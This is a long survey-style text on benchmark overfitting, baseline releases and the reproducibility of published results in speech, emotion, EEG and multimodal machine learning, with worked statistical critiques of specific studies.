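The calculation for the best of many systems suggests that years of constant use should badly inflate scores on a test set. Two studies in 2019 found less damage. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs, by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. However, the order of the systems hardly changed, and gains on the old test sets corresponded to larger gains on the new ones.

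If years of selection had rewarded lucky systems, the top systems should have lost most of their lead. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where teams can check their scores on a public test set many times, but a private one decides the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public set.

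Test-set size explains part of this. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the standard error at 75 per cent accuracy is 0.43 points, and the best score among 100 equally good independent systems would be only 1.1 points too high. With 47 test interviews, it would be about 15 points too high. The reassuring results from large image collections therefore don't carry over to a small clinical dataset.

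Speech recognition with video has produced a much more alarming result. In June 2026, Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, retested five systems that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements. Researchers in this area rely almost entirely on LRS3, a collection of TED talks with 433 hours of training data and a test set of only 0.9 hours, or 1,321 utterances. Lin and colleagues built a new test set from MultiVSR, a large collection of YouTube videos, in three steps:

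1. They measured seven properties of every utterance with software: its length, the speaker's age, gender and skin tone, how far the head turns, the background noise and the speaking rate.
2. For each utterance in the LRS3 test set, they found the five most similar ones in the new collection.
3. They picked one of the five at random, and repeated the whole draw five times to see how much the results varied.

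The table gives the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

| System | LRS3 test set | Matched new set | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 0.77 | 16.5 | 1, 2 |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 0.86 | 18.6 | 2, 3 |
| Auto-AVSR | 0.95 | 14.0 | 3, 1 |
| USR | 1.10 | 21.5 | 4, 4 |
| AV-HuBERT | 1.50 | 23.5 | 5, 5 |

A straight line through the five results has a slope of 10.4, so each additional point of error on LRS3 corresponds to about ten more on the new set. Lin and colleagues put the slopes in comparable studies of image classification and lip-reading at between 1 and 2. Errors were somewhat lower on a matched set ten times as large, from 12.9 to 21.2 per cent, and the systems ranked in the same order. Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers have overfitted their systems to LRS3, partly by picking the model versions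 that do best on its test set.

Lin and colleagues have good evidence for a large drop, but the explanation is less certain. The new utterances come from general YouTube videos instead of TED talks, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't match accent, speaking style or objects that hide the mouth. A rehearsed talk with a good microphone differs from most online video in ways that the seven measurements probably don't capture.

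The reference transcripts came from Whisper, a speech recogniser. A manual check of one hour found that 2.3 per cent of the words were wrong, which is higher than any of the five systems' error rates on LRS3. Many of the systems' errors are extra words, which account for 13.1 of the 23.5 points in AV-HuBERT's error rate. Lin and colleagues think that the systems invent words when they lack context, but clips that start slightly early or end slightly late would also produce extra words, because they contain words missing from their transcripts. These timing errors would also affect short clips most, and Whisper-Flamingo's error rate was 22.4 per cent on clips under three seconds and 8.3 per cent on longer ones.

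However, faulty clip boundaries can't explain the whole difference in error rates. Without the extra words, the five systems still get 5.9 to 8.7 per cent of the words wrong on the new set, compared with 0.6 to 1.1 per cent on LRS3.

The slope is also weak evidence for a comparison with the image studies, because it is based on only five systems whose LRS3 scores lie within three quarters of a point of each other. The test set has roughly 10,000 words, so Llama-AVSR beats Whisper-Flamingo by about nine words. When scores are close together and near zero, almost any harder test will produce a steep line.

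The ranking was more stable than the scores. Four of the five systems kept their order relative to each other, as the image classifiers did. The fifth, Auto-AVSR, rose from third to first. Its training data included AVSpeech, which was drawn from the same YouTube videos as the new test set, and Lin and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for its success.

The crowding matters more for claims about multimodality. On LRS3, adding video to sound lowered Llama-AVSR's error rate from 0.81 to 0.77 per cent, a difference of about four words in the whole test set. On the new set, adding video raised its error rate from 15.3 to 16.5 per cent. USR and Whisper-Flamingo also did worse with video there, but Auto-AVSR's error rate fell from 16.4 to 14.0 per cent. LRS3 is too small and too easy to settle whether lip movements help a system on clean speech.

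To separate the effect of reusing the test set from the effect of changing the source, someone would have to collect new TED talks and prepare them exactly as the LRS3 developers prepared the old ones. If error rates on the new talks stayed near 1 per cent, the systems would be specialised to TED talks, and years of selection on the old test set would have done little harm.

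## Releasing a baseline that others can run again

Preparing data exactly as another team did is hard even with the original recordings, because papers leave out many small decisions. Organisers can record those decisions in a baseline's files and code. An outsider who runs the baseline on the official split should then get the published score, or at least be able to find out why the scores differ.

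### What the release has to contain

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Split files that also list every excluded recording | The outsider scores a slightly different test set |
| Feature files | The outsider extracts the features again and gets different numbers |
| Preprocessing steps | Nobody can treat new recordings in the same way as the old ones |
| Code | The outsider has to guess details that the paper omits |
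| Software and model versions | An update changes a default setting, and the score moves for no visible reason |
| Trained weights | After a failed rerun, nobody can tell whether the training or the scoring went wrong |
| Seeds | Each run gives a different score, and a bug looks like bad luck |
| Selection rule | The outsider picks another checkpoint, or cannot tell whether the organisers picked theirs by its test score |
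| Validation and test scores with their spread | The outsider has nothing to check against before submitting, and cannot judge a small difference |

Exclusions are easy to miss. In AVEC 2016, a skin-conductance sensor came partly loose during one recording, so Valstar and colleagues left that person out of the test scores for skin conductance. Anyone who overlooked that sentence would score nine people instead of eight. DaiKon has a similar but larger problem. The release holds 945 conversations, but Tzirakis and colleagues could produce rapport labels for only 804 of a pool of 1,046, so at least 141 released conversations have none. Their description of the turn-taking labels gives 278 English conversations, while the split contains 481. A list of the labelled conversations for each task would clear this up.

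Some preprocessing cannot be repeated from a description. *The MuSe 2024 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Challenge* (2024) used a free online tool to remove background noise, and the provider could change or withdraw that tool. The organisers also manually corrected the sets of faces that their software had assigned to each speaker. Feature files preserve the results of such steps and can also replace recordings that organisers may not share. In MultiMediate 2026, teams receive only the features for the videos of children at play, to protect the children's privacy.

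A baseline's score can depend on the version of the software that extracts its features. For that challenge, *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of features from two versions of OpenFace, a program that measures faces. Version 2.0 supplies 714 numbers per frame and gave a CCC of 0.11 on one test set, while version 3.0 supplies 21 and gave 0.22. The listed features also differ between the MultiMediate web page, which lists wav2vec 2.0 and ImageBind, and the paper, which describes w2v-BERT 2.0 and Swin Transformer and does not mention ImageBind.

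Even with everything in the table, a retrained model may not match the published score exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum matters. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 when added from the left and 0.6 when added from the right. A graphics processor divides long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps until two runs with the same seed have visibly different scores. Releasing the trained weights avoids most of this problem because others can score the model without retraining it.

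### DaiKon's baseline step by step

Tzirakis and colleagues use one simple design for all three DaiKon tasks. For Rapport, it works like this:

1. The encoder of Whisper-small turns the conversation's mixed audio into 768 numbers about three times a second.
2. FaceNet turns each speaker's face into 512 numbers, also three times a second.
3. The program averages these numbers over a 30-second window. The audio gives 768 averages and the two faces together give 1,024.
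4. A network with two layers of 256 units turns the averages into one rapport score.

Step 3 discards the order of events, so a window that begins with a joke and ends in silence looks the same as one in which the silence comes first. The Influence system averages over a single stretch of speech and predicts ten emotions, and the Turn-Taking system averages over the last ten seconds.

The paper gives the settings needed to rebuild the systems, including the learning rate for each task, and the challenge page links to the code. The organisers trained every system once, with seed 42, and chose models by their validation scores. The challenge page of Tzirakis and colleagues has the scores for both parts, with validation before the slash and test after it:

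| Task | Audio | Video | Audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, CCC | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.39 / 0.40 |
| Turn-Taking, macro-F1 | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.63 |
| Turn-Taking, MAE in seconds | 1.53 / 1.50 | 1.57 / 1.55 | 1.53 / 1.50 |
| Rapport, CCC | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.23 / 0.26 | 0.58 / 0.59 |

In the table, audio with video never beats audio alone, and on Rapport it is clearly worse, at 0.59 against 0.68. These results do not support the statement in Hume AI's announcement that multimodal approaches generally gave the strongest results.

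A network could in principle ignore useless video, so the drop in performance needs an explanation. Tzirakis and colleagues think simply joining the averaged features adds noise. Perhaps the faces also make it easier to memorise the 661 training pairs.

Every test score is at least as good as the corresponding validation score. Choosing by validation score should favor the validation set, so the test conversations are probably a little easier. The same audio model's Turn-Taking score differs by 0.05 between the two sets of 142 conversations, which is more than the 0.03 by which audio beats audio with video on the test set. With one seed, it is unclear whether the 0.03 lead would hold in a rerun. The 0.09 gap on Rapport is more reliable because there is also a 0.07 gap on the validation data. The audio network for Rapport has only about 263,000 weights, so running ten seeds instead of one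 would have taken very little compute.

### What a rapport score measures

A CCC of 0.68 on Rapport measures agreement with the language model that produced the labels, so that model's inputs matter. For each window, it received the transcript, the transcripts of the four previous windows, and a summary of each speaker's voice. The summary listed the eight most relevant of 605 tags, such as "joy", "monotone" and "breathy", which a Hume AI model scored from the speech.

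This labelling process favours audio because it uses no video. Whisper was trained to transcribe speech, so its features carry information about both the words and the voice, and the language model scored rapport from the same two sources. Video can help only where facial expressions correlate with the words or voice. If two people smile at each other while discussing a train timetable in flat voices, the smiles don't affect the label. The gap between 0.68 and 0.26 is therefore poor evidence that people convey rapport more by voice than by face. The Influence labels have the same bias, since they also come from a model of speech.

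But the labels may not explain the whole gap. The video system was also close to guessing on Turn-Taking, where the labels record who actually spoke and when, which can fairly be taken from audio. FaceNet was trained to give one person's face similar numbers whatever the expression, and averaging over 30 seconds removes most of any remaining trace of a smile. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the video features, the organisers could have people rate a sample of test conversations from the full recordings, then score each baseline against those ratings. A video baseline built on facial movements would also help.

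The last step of the labelling also affects the scores. The organisers smooth the raw scores with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each score with a weighted average of its neighbours. A window $k$ places away gets the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-k^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{\sum_j e^{-j^2/(2\sigma^2)}}$$

With the organisers' value of $\sigma = 1.5$ windows, $w_0$ is 0.27. Nearly three quarters of a window's label therefore comes from other windows, half of that from later ones, while the baseline uses only that window's features. A team that averages its predictions over neighbouring windows would probably score higher than the baseline without predicting rapport any better in the ordinary sense.

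### Other organisers' practice

Lian and colleagues report standard deviations for the listener track of MER 2026, which describe the variation between training runs on the same 574 test clips. The best video system has an accuracy of 60.61 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.44 points. Readers also need the standard error, because the score would change more on a different set of 574 clips, by about 2 points even if the clips are independent.

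Lian and colleagues write that they selected models by five-fold cross-validation on the labelled data, but their choice of features to combine does not fit this. They describe HuBERT-base as the best audio encoder, although HuBERT-large scored higher on the labelled data, at 76.51 per cent against 72.78. HuBERT-base led only on the test set, by 35.74 to 35.25, and the choice of text encoder follows the same pattern. The test scores seem to have guided these choices, but the combined system still scored lower than video alone, at 57.44 per cent against 58.88.

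Selecting strictly by score on the labelled data would have done worse, because the combination that scored highest there, with 82.01 per cent, scored 55.24 on the test set. The labelled clips show the emotions of speakers and the test clips show those of listeners, so a good score on one is a poor predictor of a good score on the other. The results for the remaining tracks are single scores with no measure of spread.

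MuSe 2024 goes further with its code. Its GitHub repository, *MuSe-2024 Baseline Model* (amirip), includes a list of required packages, seed options, and a script for each task that reruns the baseline on every feature set. Trained weights are available only to registered participants. According to the instructions, exact reproduction "can not be expected" because results depend on the hardware. The warning is honest, but a tolerance would be more useful. If the organisers had reported, for example, that reruns on three kinds of machine stayed within 0.005 of the published 0.8682 on the humour task, an outsider who got 0.85 would know that something was wrong.

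Valstar and colleagues state that they avoided optimising the AVEC 2016 baselines on the test data and used open-source software to make the results easier to reproduce. For depression, they tried 28 combinations of settings per signal on the development interviews, and they list all the options.

They also give both development and test scores, which differ a lot. In the emotion task, the combined system had a CCC for arousal (how agitated or calm a person is) of 0.821 on the development data and 0.683 on the test data. They had fitted the weights for combining the signals on those same development recordings, so 0.821 was bound to be too high. A team that compared its own development score with it would be comparing itself with a system partly trained on the development labels.

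In MultiMediate 2026, Funk and colleagues trained a baseline network on each of ten feature sets and kept the one that scored best on the test data. They did this separately for adults' conversations, children playing together and children playing with a robot. They publish all the scores and call the result an upper bound for their design, so readers are not misled. But a baseline chosen this way does not show what the same network would score for an entrant who chose features without using the test data.

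### Why a weak baseline flatters later work

Even with that advantage, the MultiMediate baseline was easy to beat. On the adult conversations it had an average CCC of 0.45. The best entry of 2026 reached 0.74, which is 0.29 above the baseline but only 0.04 above the 2025 winner's 0.70. Funk and colleagues include the 2025 score in the same table and conclude that progress seems to be levelling off.

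Tuning can make as much difference as the choice of method. In an early version of the analysis in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), the proposed system scored about 41 points higher than an untuned linear classifier on three sound datasets. On one of them, the classifier scored about 55 per cent and the system about 97. A tuned version of XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, scored about 90 there, which cut the gain to about 7 points. On the other two datasets, gains of 18 to 19 points remained.

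Leakage can make a weak baseline more misleading. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) compares joining several finished models through their internal features with joining them through their predictions alone. In one test, using the features appeared to improve AUROC by 0.232, but this advantage fell to 0.060 when the comparison included a stronger method based on predictions. The weak baseline had therefore inflated the advantage by 0.172. Removing duplicate rows from the training data reduced this inflation to 0.096.

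The problem is common in graph machine learning, where models learn from networks of linked items. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used a language model to collect 27,723 results from 885 papers in the field. Of these papers, 67.1 per cent reported a significantly lower score for at least one method than another paper had already published.

That figure probably overstates the problem. Ritzert tests each difference at the 5 per cent level without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent, a paper with 20 baseline results would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in this direction ($1 - 0.975^{20}$). Ritzert also compares each result with the best earlier score, which may be high by chance, and some of the scores may come from incompatible set-ups. The rate was lower for a group of datasets whose organisers maintain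 a leaderboard, where authors can easily look up the best known score.

Organisers can do several things about this:

- Tune the baseline as carefully as a serious entrant would, and state how many settings they tried. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same advice for its field, and recommends comparing a new method with several baselines of increasing strength.
- Publish a trivial baseline, such as a constant answer, next to a strong one. In a series that returns every year, last year's winner is the obvious strong one.
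- Add the cheap improvements that everyone will find anyway. For DaiKon's Rapport task, this would include averaging predictions over neighbouring windows.
- Keep a public list of scores up to date after the challenge ends.

A simple baseline can also be useful, because a newcomer can read and run a two-layer network in an afternoon. Tzirakis and colleagues deliberately kept theirs simple. Organisers can release both a simple baseline and a strong system. If they release only the simple one, beating it suggests little more than that an entry works.

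### When the data disappear

Many datasets are only lists of links to online videos, and once a video's owner or the platform deletes it, outsiders can no longer rerun a baseline on it. AudioSet, which Google released in 2017, contains 2,085,544 ten-second clips from YouTube, and according to *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024) about 18 per cent were gone by March 2024. Its evaluation set had 20,383 clips in *PSLA* (2021), but *Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder* (2022) reports that only 17,249 could be downloaded, about 15 per cent fewer.

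Losing clips changes a system's score unless the lost clips are typical. Suppose that 15 per cent of the clips are missing, and that a system is right on 60 per cent of the surviving clips and would have been right on 50 per cent of the missing ones. It would have scored 58.5 per cent on the full set, so the deletions raised its score by 1.5 points. An equally accurate system tested before the deletions would look worse. In *Audio-Language Models for Audio-Centric Tasks*, Su, Bai and colleagues (2025) name missing clips and overlap between datasets as two problems that make published comparisons in their field unreliable.

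Training data shrink as well. *Semantic Noise Reduction via Teacher-Guided Dual-Path Audio-Visual Representation Learning* (2026) reports that about 350,000 of AudioSet's roughly two million clips were unavailable and another 50,000 were faulty. That should leave about 1.6 million, but the final training set has 1,390,395. Without a list of identifiers, readers cannot determine why the other 200,000 or so are missing.

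At a minimum, researchers can publish such a list, and some do. *LLark* (2023) lists the exact identifiers of the clips it used from MusicCaps, a set of 5,500 captioned music clips that shrinks in the same way. *MR. Video* (2025) names the four videos that had vanished from a benchmark by March 2025 and excludes them from its score. *HAPACT* (2026) supplies identifiers and timestamps for videos from a single YouTube channel of film clips, which lost only 0.3 per cent of its videos in eight months of 2020. However, identifiers only help while the videos remain available.

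If the licence allows it, organisers should store the recordings, or at least the features. They can also publish the baseline's prediction for every test clip. A later researcher with the labels could then recompute the baseline's score on the clips that are still available and compare a new system with it on the same clips. If the labels are still secret, the organisers can do this calculation. Publishing the predictions reveals nothing new, since any team can run the released baseline on the test recordings.

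Shared tasks that record their own participants don't depend on YouTube, but access can still end. DaiKon's licence covers only the challenge, so a researcher who wants to check the 0.68 in a few years will need new permission from Hume AI, which will need to have kept the files.

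## How often published results can be reproduced

If the data and code are still available, an outsider can check a published score by rerunning the system. Several teams have done this for many systems, and their success rates vary widely, partly because they define success differently.

### How to rerun a result

The work has four steps:

1. Collect the data, the split, the code and, if the developers released them, the trained weights.
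2. Score the released weights on the original test data. This checks the test files and the scoring script without any training.
3. Retrain the system with the paper's own split and settings, several times with different seeds.
4. Look for flaws in the paper's protocol, such as speaker overlap or selection on the test set. If there are any, correct them and retrain.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
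| The same score | The paper, the code and the data agree |
| The same score, but only under the paper's own protocol | The score depends on a choice that other papers make differently |
| A lower score under a corrected protocol | Part of the score probably came from an error |
| No score, because the code is missing or fails | Nobody can tell whether the result holds |

Without step 4, even a leaky result reproduces perfectly.

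"The same score" also needs a tolerance for the variation between seeds. Suppose that someone reruns a system $n$ times and gets an average of $m$ with a standard deviation of $s$. If the paper reported one ordinary run, its score should fall within

$$m \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.78 for five runs and 95 per cent coverage. With five reruns that average 60 per cent and have a standard deviation of 1 point, the range is 57 to 63. A published 62 is compatible with the reruns, and a published 66 is not. The large rerun studies use looser rules than this or state none.

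### IEMOCAP and the figure of 80.77 per cent

IEMOCAP is the most cited dataset in speech emotion recognition, and it has no official test set. Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023), in *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, collected 26 published results on it from 18 papers. The papers made incompatible choices in three respects:

- Nine of the 18 report scores from random splits, with the same speakers in training and test data.
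- Some test only on the improvised conversations and leave out the scripted ones.
- Most merge the "excited" clips with the "happy" ones, which gives 5,531 clips in four classes, but a few drop the happy clips and keep only the excited ones.

These choices can affect a score more than the system does. One network, GLAM, has a published accuracy of 71.44 per cent on the scripted part, 73.70 on both parts together and 81.18 on the improvised part. Four other systems have published scores from both random splits and splits that separate the speakers, and all four score between 6.5 and 6.9 points lower on the latter.

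Antoniou and colleagues recommended a common protocol with the merged classes and ten folds, each with one speaker for testing, one for validation and eight for training. They then tried to rerun the papers that had public code.

| What happened | Papers |
|---|---|
| The rerun confirmed the result | 5 |
| The rerun matched only under the paper's own protocol | 1 |
| The code did not run | 3 |
| Code was public, but Antoniou and colleagues skipped it as nearly identical to another paper's | 2 |
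| No public code | 7 |

The criterion for a confirmed result is generous. Retraining one system gave 71.43 per cent against a published 70.23, which is clearly a match. Another scored 69.2 against 71.64, and a third scored 68.05 against 73.2, although the third system's published figure covered only one of the five sessions. The only exact match, at 78.15 per cent, was for a system whose developers had released the trained weights.

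GLAM matched its published score only under its own protocol. It scored 63.82 per cent under the recommended protocol, about ten points below the published 73.70. Antoniou and colleagues interpret the drop as a warning about leaving out the happy clips. But the recommended protocol also separates the speakers, which lowered the four other systems' scores by almost seven points, so speaker overlap may account for most of GLAM's drop.

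A year later, Wu, Chou and colleagues (2024) wrote in *EMO-SUPERB* that 80.77 per cent of papers on speech emotion recognition have results that cannot be reproduced. They credited the figure to Antoniou and colleagues, who give no such percentage. It probably comes from Antoniou and colleagues' two tables of published results, which have 26 rows. Subtracting the five confirmed systems leaves 21, which is 80.77 per cent of 26.

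If so, it counts papers that nobody tried to rerun as failures. It also counts some papers several times. One confirmed paper fills four rows, so it would contribute one success and three failures. The same data do show that three of the nine papers Antoniou and colleagues tested had code that did not run, and that ten of all 18 papers (56 per cent) had no working public code. These figures describe a sample of recent papers on one dataset, not the whole field.

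Wu and colleagues also write that leaky splits raise scores by 4.011 per cent. This is the difference between the average scores in the two tables, 76.22 for random splits and 72.21 for separate speakers, when each score is the recall (the share of a class's clips that the system recognises) averaged over the four emotions. But most of the systems in the two tables are different. The four systems tested both ways give a better estimate, and the effect is larger for them.

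*EMO-SUPERB* provides fixed splits for six emotion datasets, along with code, trained weights, training logs and prediction files. Wu and colleagues put both partners of a conversation in the same part of a split, because one person's clips often contain some of the other's speech. By contrast, the protocol of Antoniou and colleagues always puts the test speaker's partner in the training or validation data. They consider five folds and ten folds equally reasonable, and attribute the slightly higher scores with ten to the larger training sets. One system in their list rose from 69.80 to 71.64 per cent when its developers switched from five folds to ten. The partner's voice could explain part of that gain.

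Neither study settled the matter for IEMOCAP. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025) reports that some researchers still hold out one speaker at a time and others one session. The situation is better for MSP-Podcast, a newer and much larger collection of emotional speech from podcasts, because it has official parts that separate the speakers. But its developers publish a new release about once a year, with more recordings and corrected labels, so scores from different years are hard to compare. Even within release 1.11, Wu and colleagues merged the two official test parts, while Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used only the first.

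### Emotion from brain signals

For *LibEMER*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with 21 methods for recognising emotions from EEG combined with other signals, such as eye movements or heart activity. They accepted a rebuilt method into their library if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the published figure, and ten methods were kept. Because an accepted method could still be several points off the published figure, a rerun that meets this threshold can still leave the published result in doubt.

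The reproduced scores were all within 10 per cent of the published ones because methods had to meet that margin to be accepted. Liu and colleagues do not explain whether the other eleven methods missed the margin or dropped out for another reason. In the accepted methods' 13 comparisons with published scores, nine reproduced scores were lower and four were higher. Six of the nine declines were between 7.9 and 9.8 points, just below the limit, which suggests that some methods with larger declines were not accepted.

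Liu and colleagues attribute the gaps between published and reproduced scores to details missing from the papers and unavoidable differences in hardware and software. Differences in hardware should raise scores about as often as they lower them, but the average decline was 7.0 points and the average gain only 2.2. Missing details could explain the imbalance, because someone who has to guess a setting will usually choose a worse one than the developers did. Inflated published scores could also explain it. Liu and colleagues observed that most studies have no validation set and report the model's best test score from any point in training.

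They then retrained all ten methods with separate training, validation and test sets, preparing the signals the same way for each method. The table shows the percentage accuracy of nine of them on new recordings of people who also appear in the training data. Guessing gives about 33 per cent on SEED, 20 on SEED-V and 50 on DEAP.

| Method | Dataset | Published | Rerun as published | Common protocol |
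|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDDAE | SEED | 88.98 | 80.37 | 79.23 |
| DCCA | SEED | 94.58 | 86.50 | 71.88 |
| Bimodal LSTM | SEED | 93.97 | 84.21 | 66.99 |
| MCAF | SEED | 96.26 | 88.32 | 52.11 |
| DCCA-AM | SEED-V | 85.30 | 76.84 | 35.38 |
| G2G | SEED-V | 83.87 | 82.21 | 26.45 |
| CRNN | DEAP | 91.05 | 87.05 | 59.36 |
| HetEmotionNet | DEAP | 97.66 | 88.17 | 56.22 |
| CMCM | DEAP | 79.62 | 81.51 | 55.90 |

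The rerun of CMCM beat the published score, so the model would pass an ordinary reproduction test, but under the common protocol it does little better than guessing. Choosing the best moment on the test set probably can't alone explain a drop of 25 points or more. The drops are about as large as those Alavi and Williamson found in attention decoding when they held out whole trials instead of random windows. Some of the original protocols may therefore have had windows from the same trial in both training and test data, although Liu and colleagues write that the usual two-way split involves no leakage.

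The common protocol may also be too harsh on some datasets. On SEED-V, six of the nine methods tested scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and MCAF scored 7.64 per cent. Each person watches 15 videos per session, so a 3:1:1 split gives nine videos for training, three for validation and three for testing. If each of the five emotions has three videos, every video used for testing leaves one fewer example of its emotion for training and validation. The model is then trained on fewer examples of that emotion than of the others, and tends to predict another emotion instead. If all three test videos show the same emotion, the training set has no examples of it and the accuracy is zero. The scores in the last column are therefore fairly good evidence that the published scores were too high, but not of how well the methods would do on a larger test set.

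### Seeds, settings and missing steps

In *Where Does the Performance Improvement Come From?*, Rao, Qi and colleagues (2022) tried to rerun eleven systems that match pictures with captions, five that start from a large pretrained model and six that do not. They used two standard collections, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, and measured R@1, as Weck and Serra did for sound effects.

Two of the five pretrained systems had neither public code nor enough detail in their papers to reproduce their results. Two others matched their published R@1 on Flickr30k, with 62.3 against 62.2 and 59.1 against 58.2. The fifth, UNITER, reached only 62.9 against a published 72.5. Its developers trained it on hard negatives, which are wrong captions that the model can barely distinguish from the right one. Rao and colleagues left this step out because they estimated that finding these captions for MS-COCO would take about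 125 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, before any training. UNITER's code and weights were public, so its result is reproducible in principle, but only with a lot of computing power.

The six smaller systems all had public code, but Rao and colleagues first had to update much of it because it was written for outdated software. They noticed that nearly all the methods add the validation data to the training data to get higher test scores. Unless a team has fixed every setting beforehand, it then has only the test data for choosing the remaining settings.

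They also trained each of the six smaller systems ten times on Flickr30k with different seeds. In the least stable one, the scores spanned roughly ten points. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, so this system has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Two consequences follow:

- The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a team that reports its best run gains about 5 points.
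- Two honest teams that each run the system once will get scores more than 5 points apart about 28 per cent of the time.

An outsider who scores 5 points below the paper with this system learns very little from the difference. This system varied the most of the six, so it is not typical.

Training settings can affect results as much as random seeds. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained 43 audio models with the same learning rate and number of passes over the data. Three well-known pretrained models scored exactly at the guessing rate on all three tasks, probably because the learning rate was too high for them. If a paper omits its learning rate, an outsider could easily get the same result and conclude that the system does not work. Tuning another model, HuBERT-large, raised its score on MSP-Podcast from 0.570 to 0.624, but the researchers chose the best settings by test score, so the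 gain is somewhat overstated.

### Nineteen fusion methods against one baseline

Rerunning a system with its own code can't show whether it beats a rival that its developers tuned less carefully. To find out, Rheude and colleagues wrote their own versions of 19 methods for combining signals and tested them all in the same way. Their study, first posted in December 2025, uses nine datasets with between 2,199 and 488,131 samples and between 2 and 23 kinds of signal. Five contain videos of people expressing emotions or opinions, and four contain medical data such as X-rays and laboratory values. Every test used five folds, with no person in more than one fold.

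Rheude and colleagues ran 500 trials to find good settings for the baseline, the simple transformer network that beat AUG on CREMA-D. They ran another 100 trials for each of the other methods, starting from these settings.

They compared methods with the baseline in four steps:

1. For each dataset and fold, they subtracted one score from the other.
2. They allowed for the fact that any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their data. They assumed a correlation of 0.2 between folds, which makes the variance of a five-fold average 1.8 times as large as it would be with independent folds.
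3. From the differences on all the datasets, they estimated how the difference varies from one dataset to another, and how likely three outcomes are on a new dataset: the method wins by more than one percentage point, the baseline does, or they are within one point of each other.
4. They repeated the calculation for many versions of the estimate that fit the data, and counted how often each outcome was the most likely of the three.

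The table gives results for some of the 16 methods in the main comparison. Rheude and colleagues found that the other three methods, which are designed for missing signals, did about as well as the baseline when signals were missing.

| Compared with the baseline | Baseline wins | Within one point | Method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled Mamba | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| MulT | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
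| ARL | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| MMPareto | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| OGM | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| AUG | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| DGL | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Best single signal | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

The highest value for any fusion method in the last column is 0.30, for Coupled Mamba. This means that a clear win was its most likely outcome in 30 per cent of the estimates, which is not quite the same as a 30 per cent chance of a clear win. The best single signal is more likely to beat the baseline than any fusion method is, but it also loses more often than not. The comparison slightly favours the single signal because the researchers picked it after seeing the scores.

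The result for Coupled Mamba, the strongest method, depends on the one-point margin. Its value rises from 0.30 to 0.64 with a half-point margin and falls to 0.04 with a two-point margin. Its average lead over the baseline is about 0.6 points, so it may well be slightly better. It also takes about twenty times as long to train on the one dataset where Rheude and colleagues measured training time.

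They also surveyed how recent papers on multimodal methods test their systems. By their count, 82 per cent compare their system with a single-signal one, but only 21 per cent give error bars and 11 per cent use cross-validation. None reports a systematic search for settings or a significance test. Readers of most of these papers therefore can't tell whether a reported gain is real or due to the choice of random seed.

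Rheude and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. Some methods are designed for two particular signals and may do badly outside that setting. The researchers checked only one method, AUG, to see whether starting from the baseline's settings had hurt its performance. They also left out methods that depend on large-scale pretraining.

Their detailed scores give two further reasons for caution. On CREMA-D, their version of MMPareto has an accuracy of 44.0 per cent, below the 60.8 per cent of a sound-only model. Burenko and Vetrov got 61.2 per cent from the same method, also with separate actors, so something probably went wrong in the new version or its tuning. On MOSI, the smallest dataset, text alone scored 40.8 per cent, more than the baseline (32.3 per cent) and every fusion method. A well-trained fusion network should be able to ignore the sound and video, so probably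 none of these networks was at its best there. Combining signals can clearly help when there is enough data. On the largest dataset, with 23 kinds of health data from almost half a million people, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.796, against 0.756 for the best single source.

The developers of the 19 methods do not seem to have published a reply. They could fairly object that a failed reimplementation is weak evidence against a method, but this objection is weaker for DGL and ARL, whose scores on CREMA-D also fell by about ten points when Rheude and colleagues corrected the protocol in the official code.

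### Fifteen years on one split

The children's speech data from the INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge has a fixed split, so Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues could compare new models with the 2009 entries without rerunning them. IEMOCAP does not allow this comparison. Rebuilding the winning 2009 system from its description would be slow and uncertain, because it used expert knowledge to group the emotions into a hierarchy. The table gives the recall averaged over the classes.

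| System | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 baseline | 0.677 | 0.382 |
| 2009 winners | 0.703 | 0.417 |
| Combination of the best 2009 entries | 0.712 | 0.440 |
| Best of 43 newer models, same settings for all | 0.692 | 0.428 |
| Best newer model after tuning | 0.717 | 0.454 |

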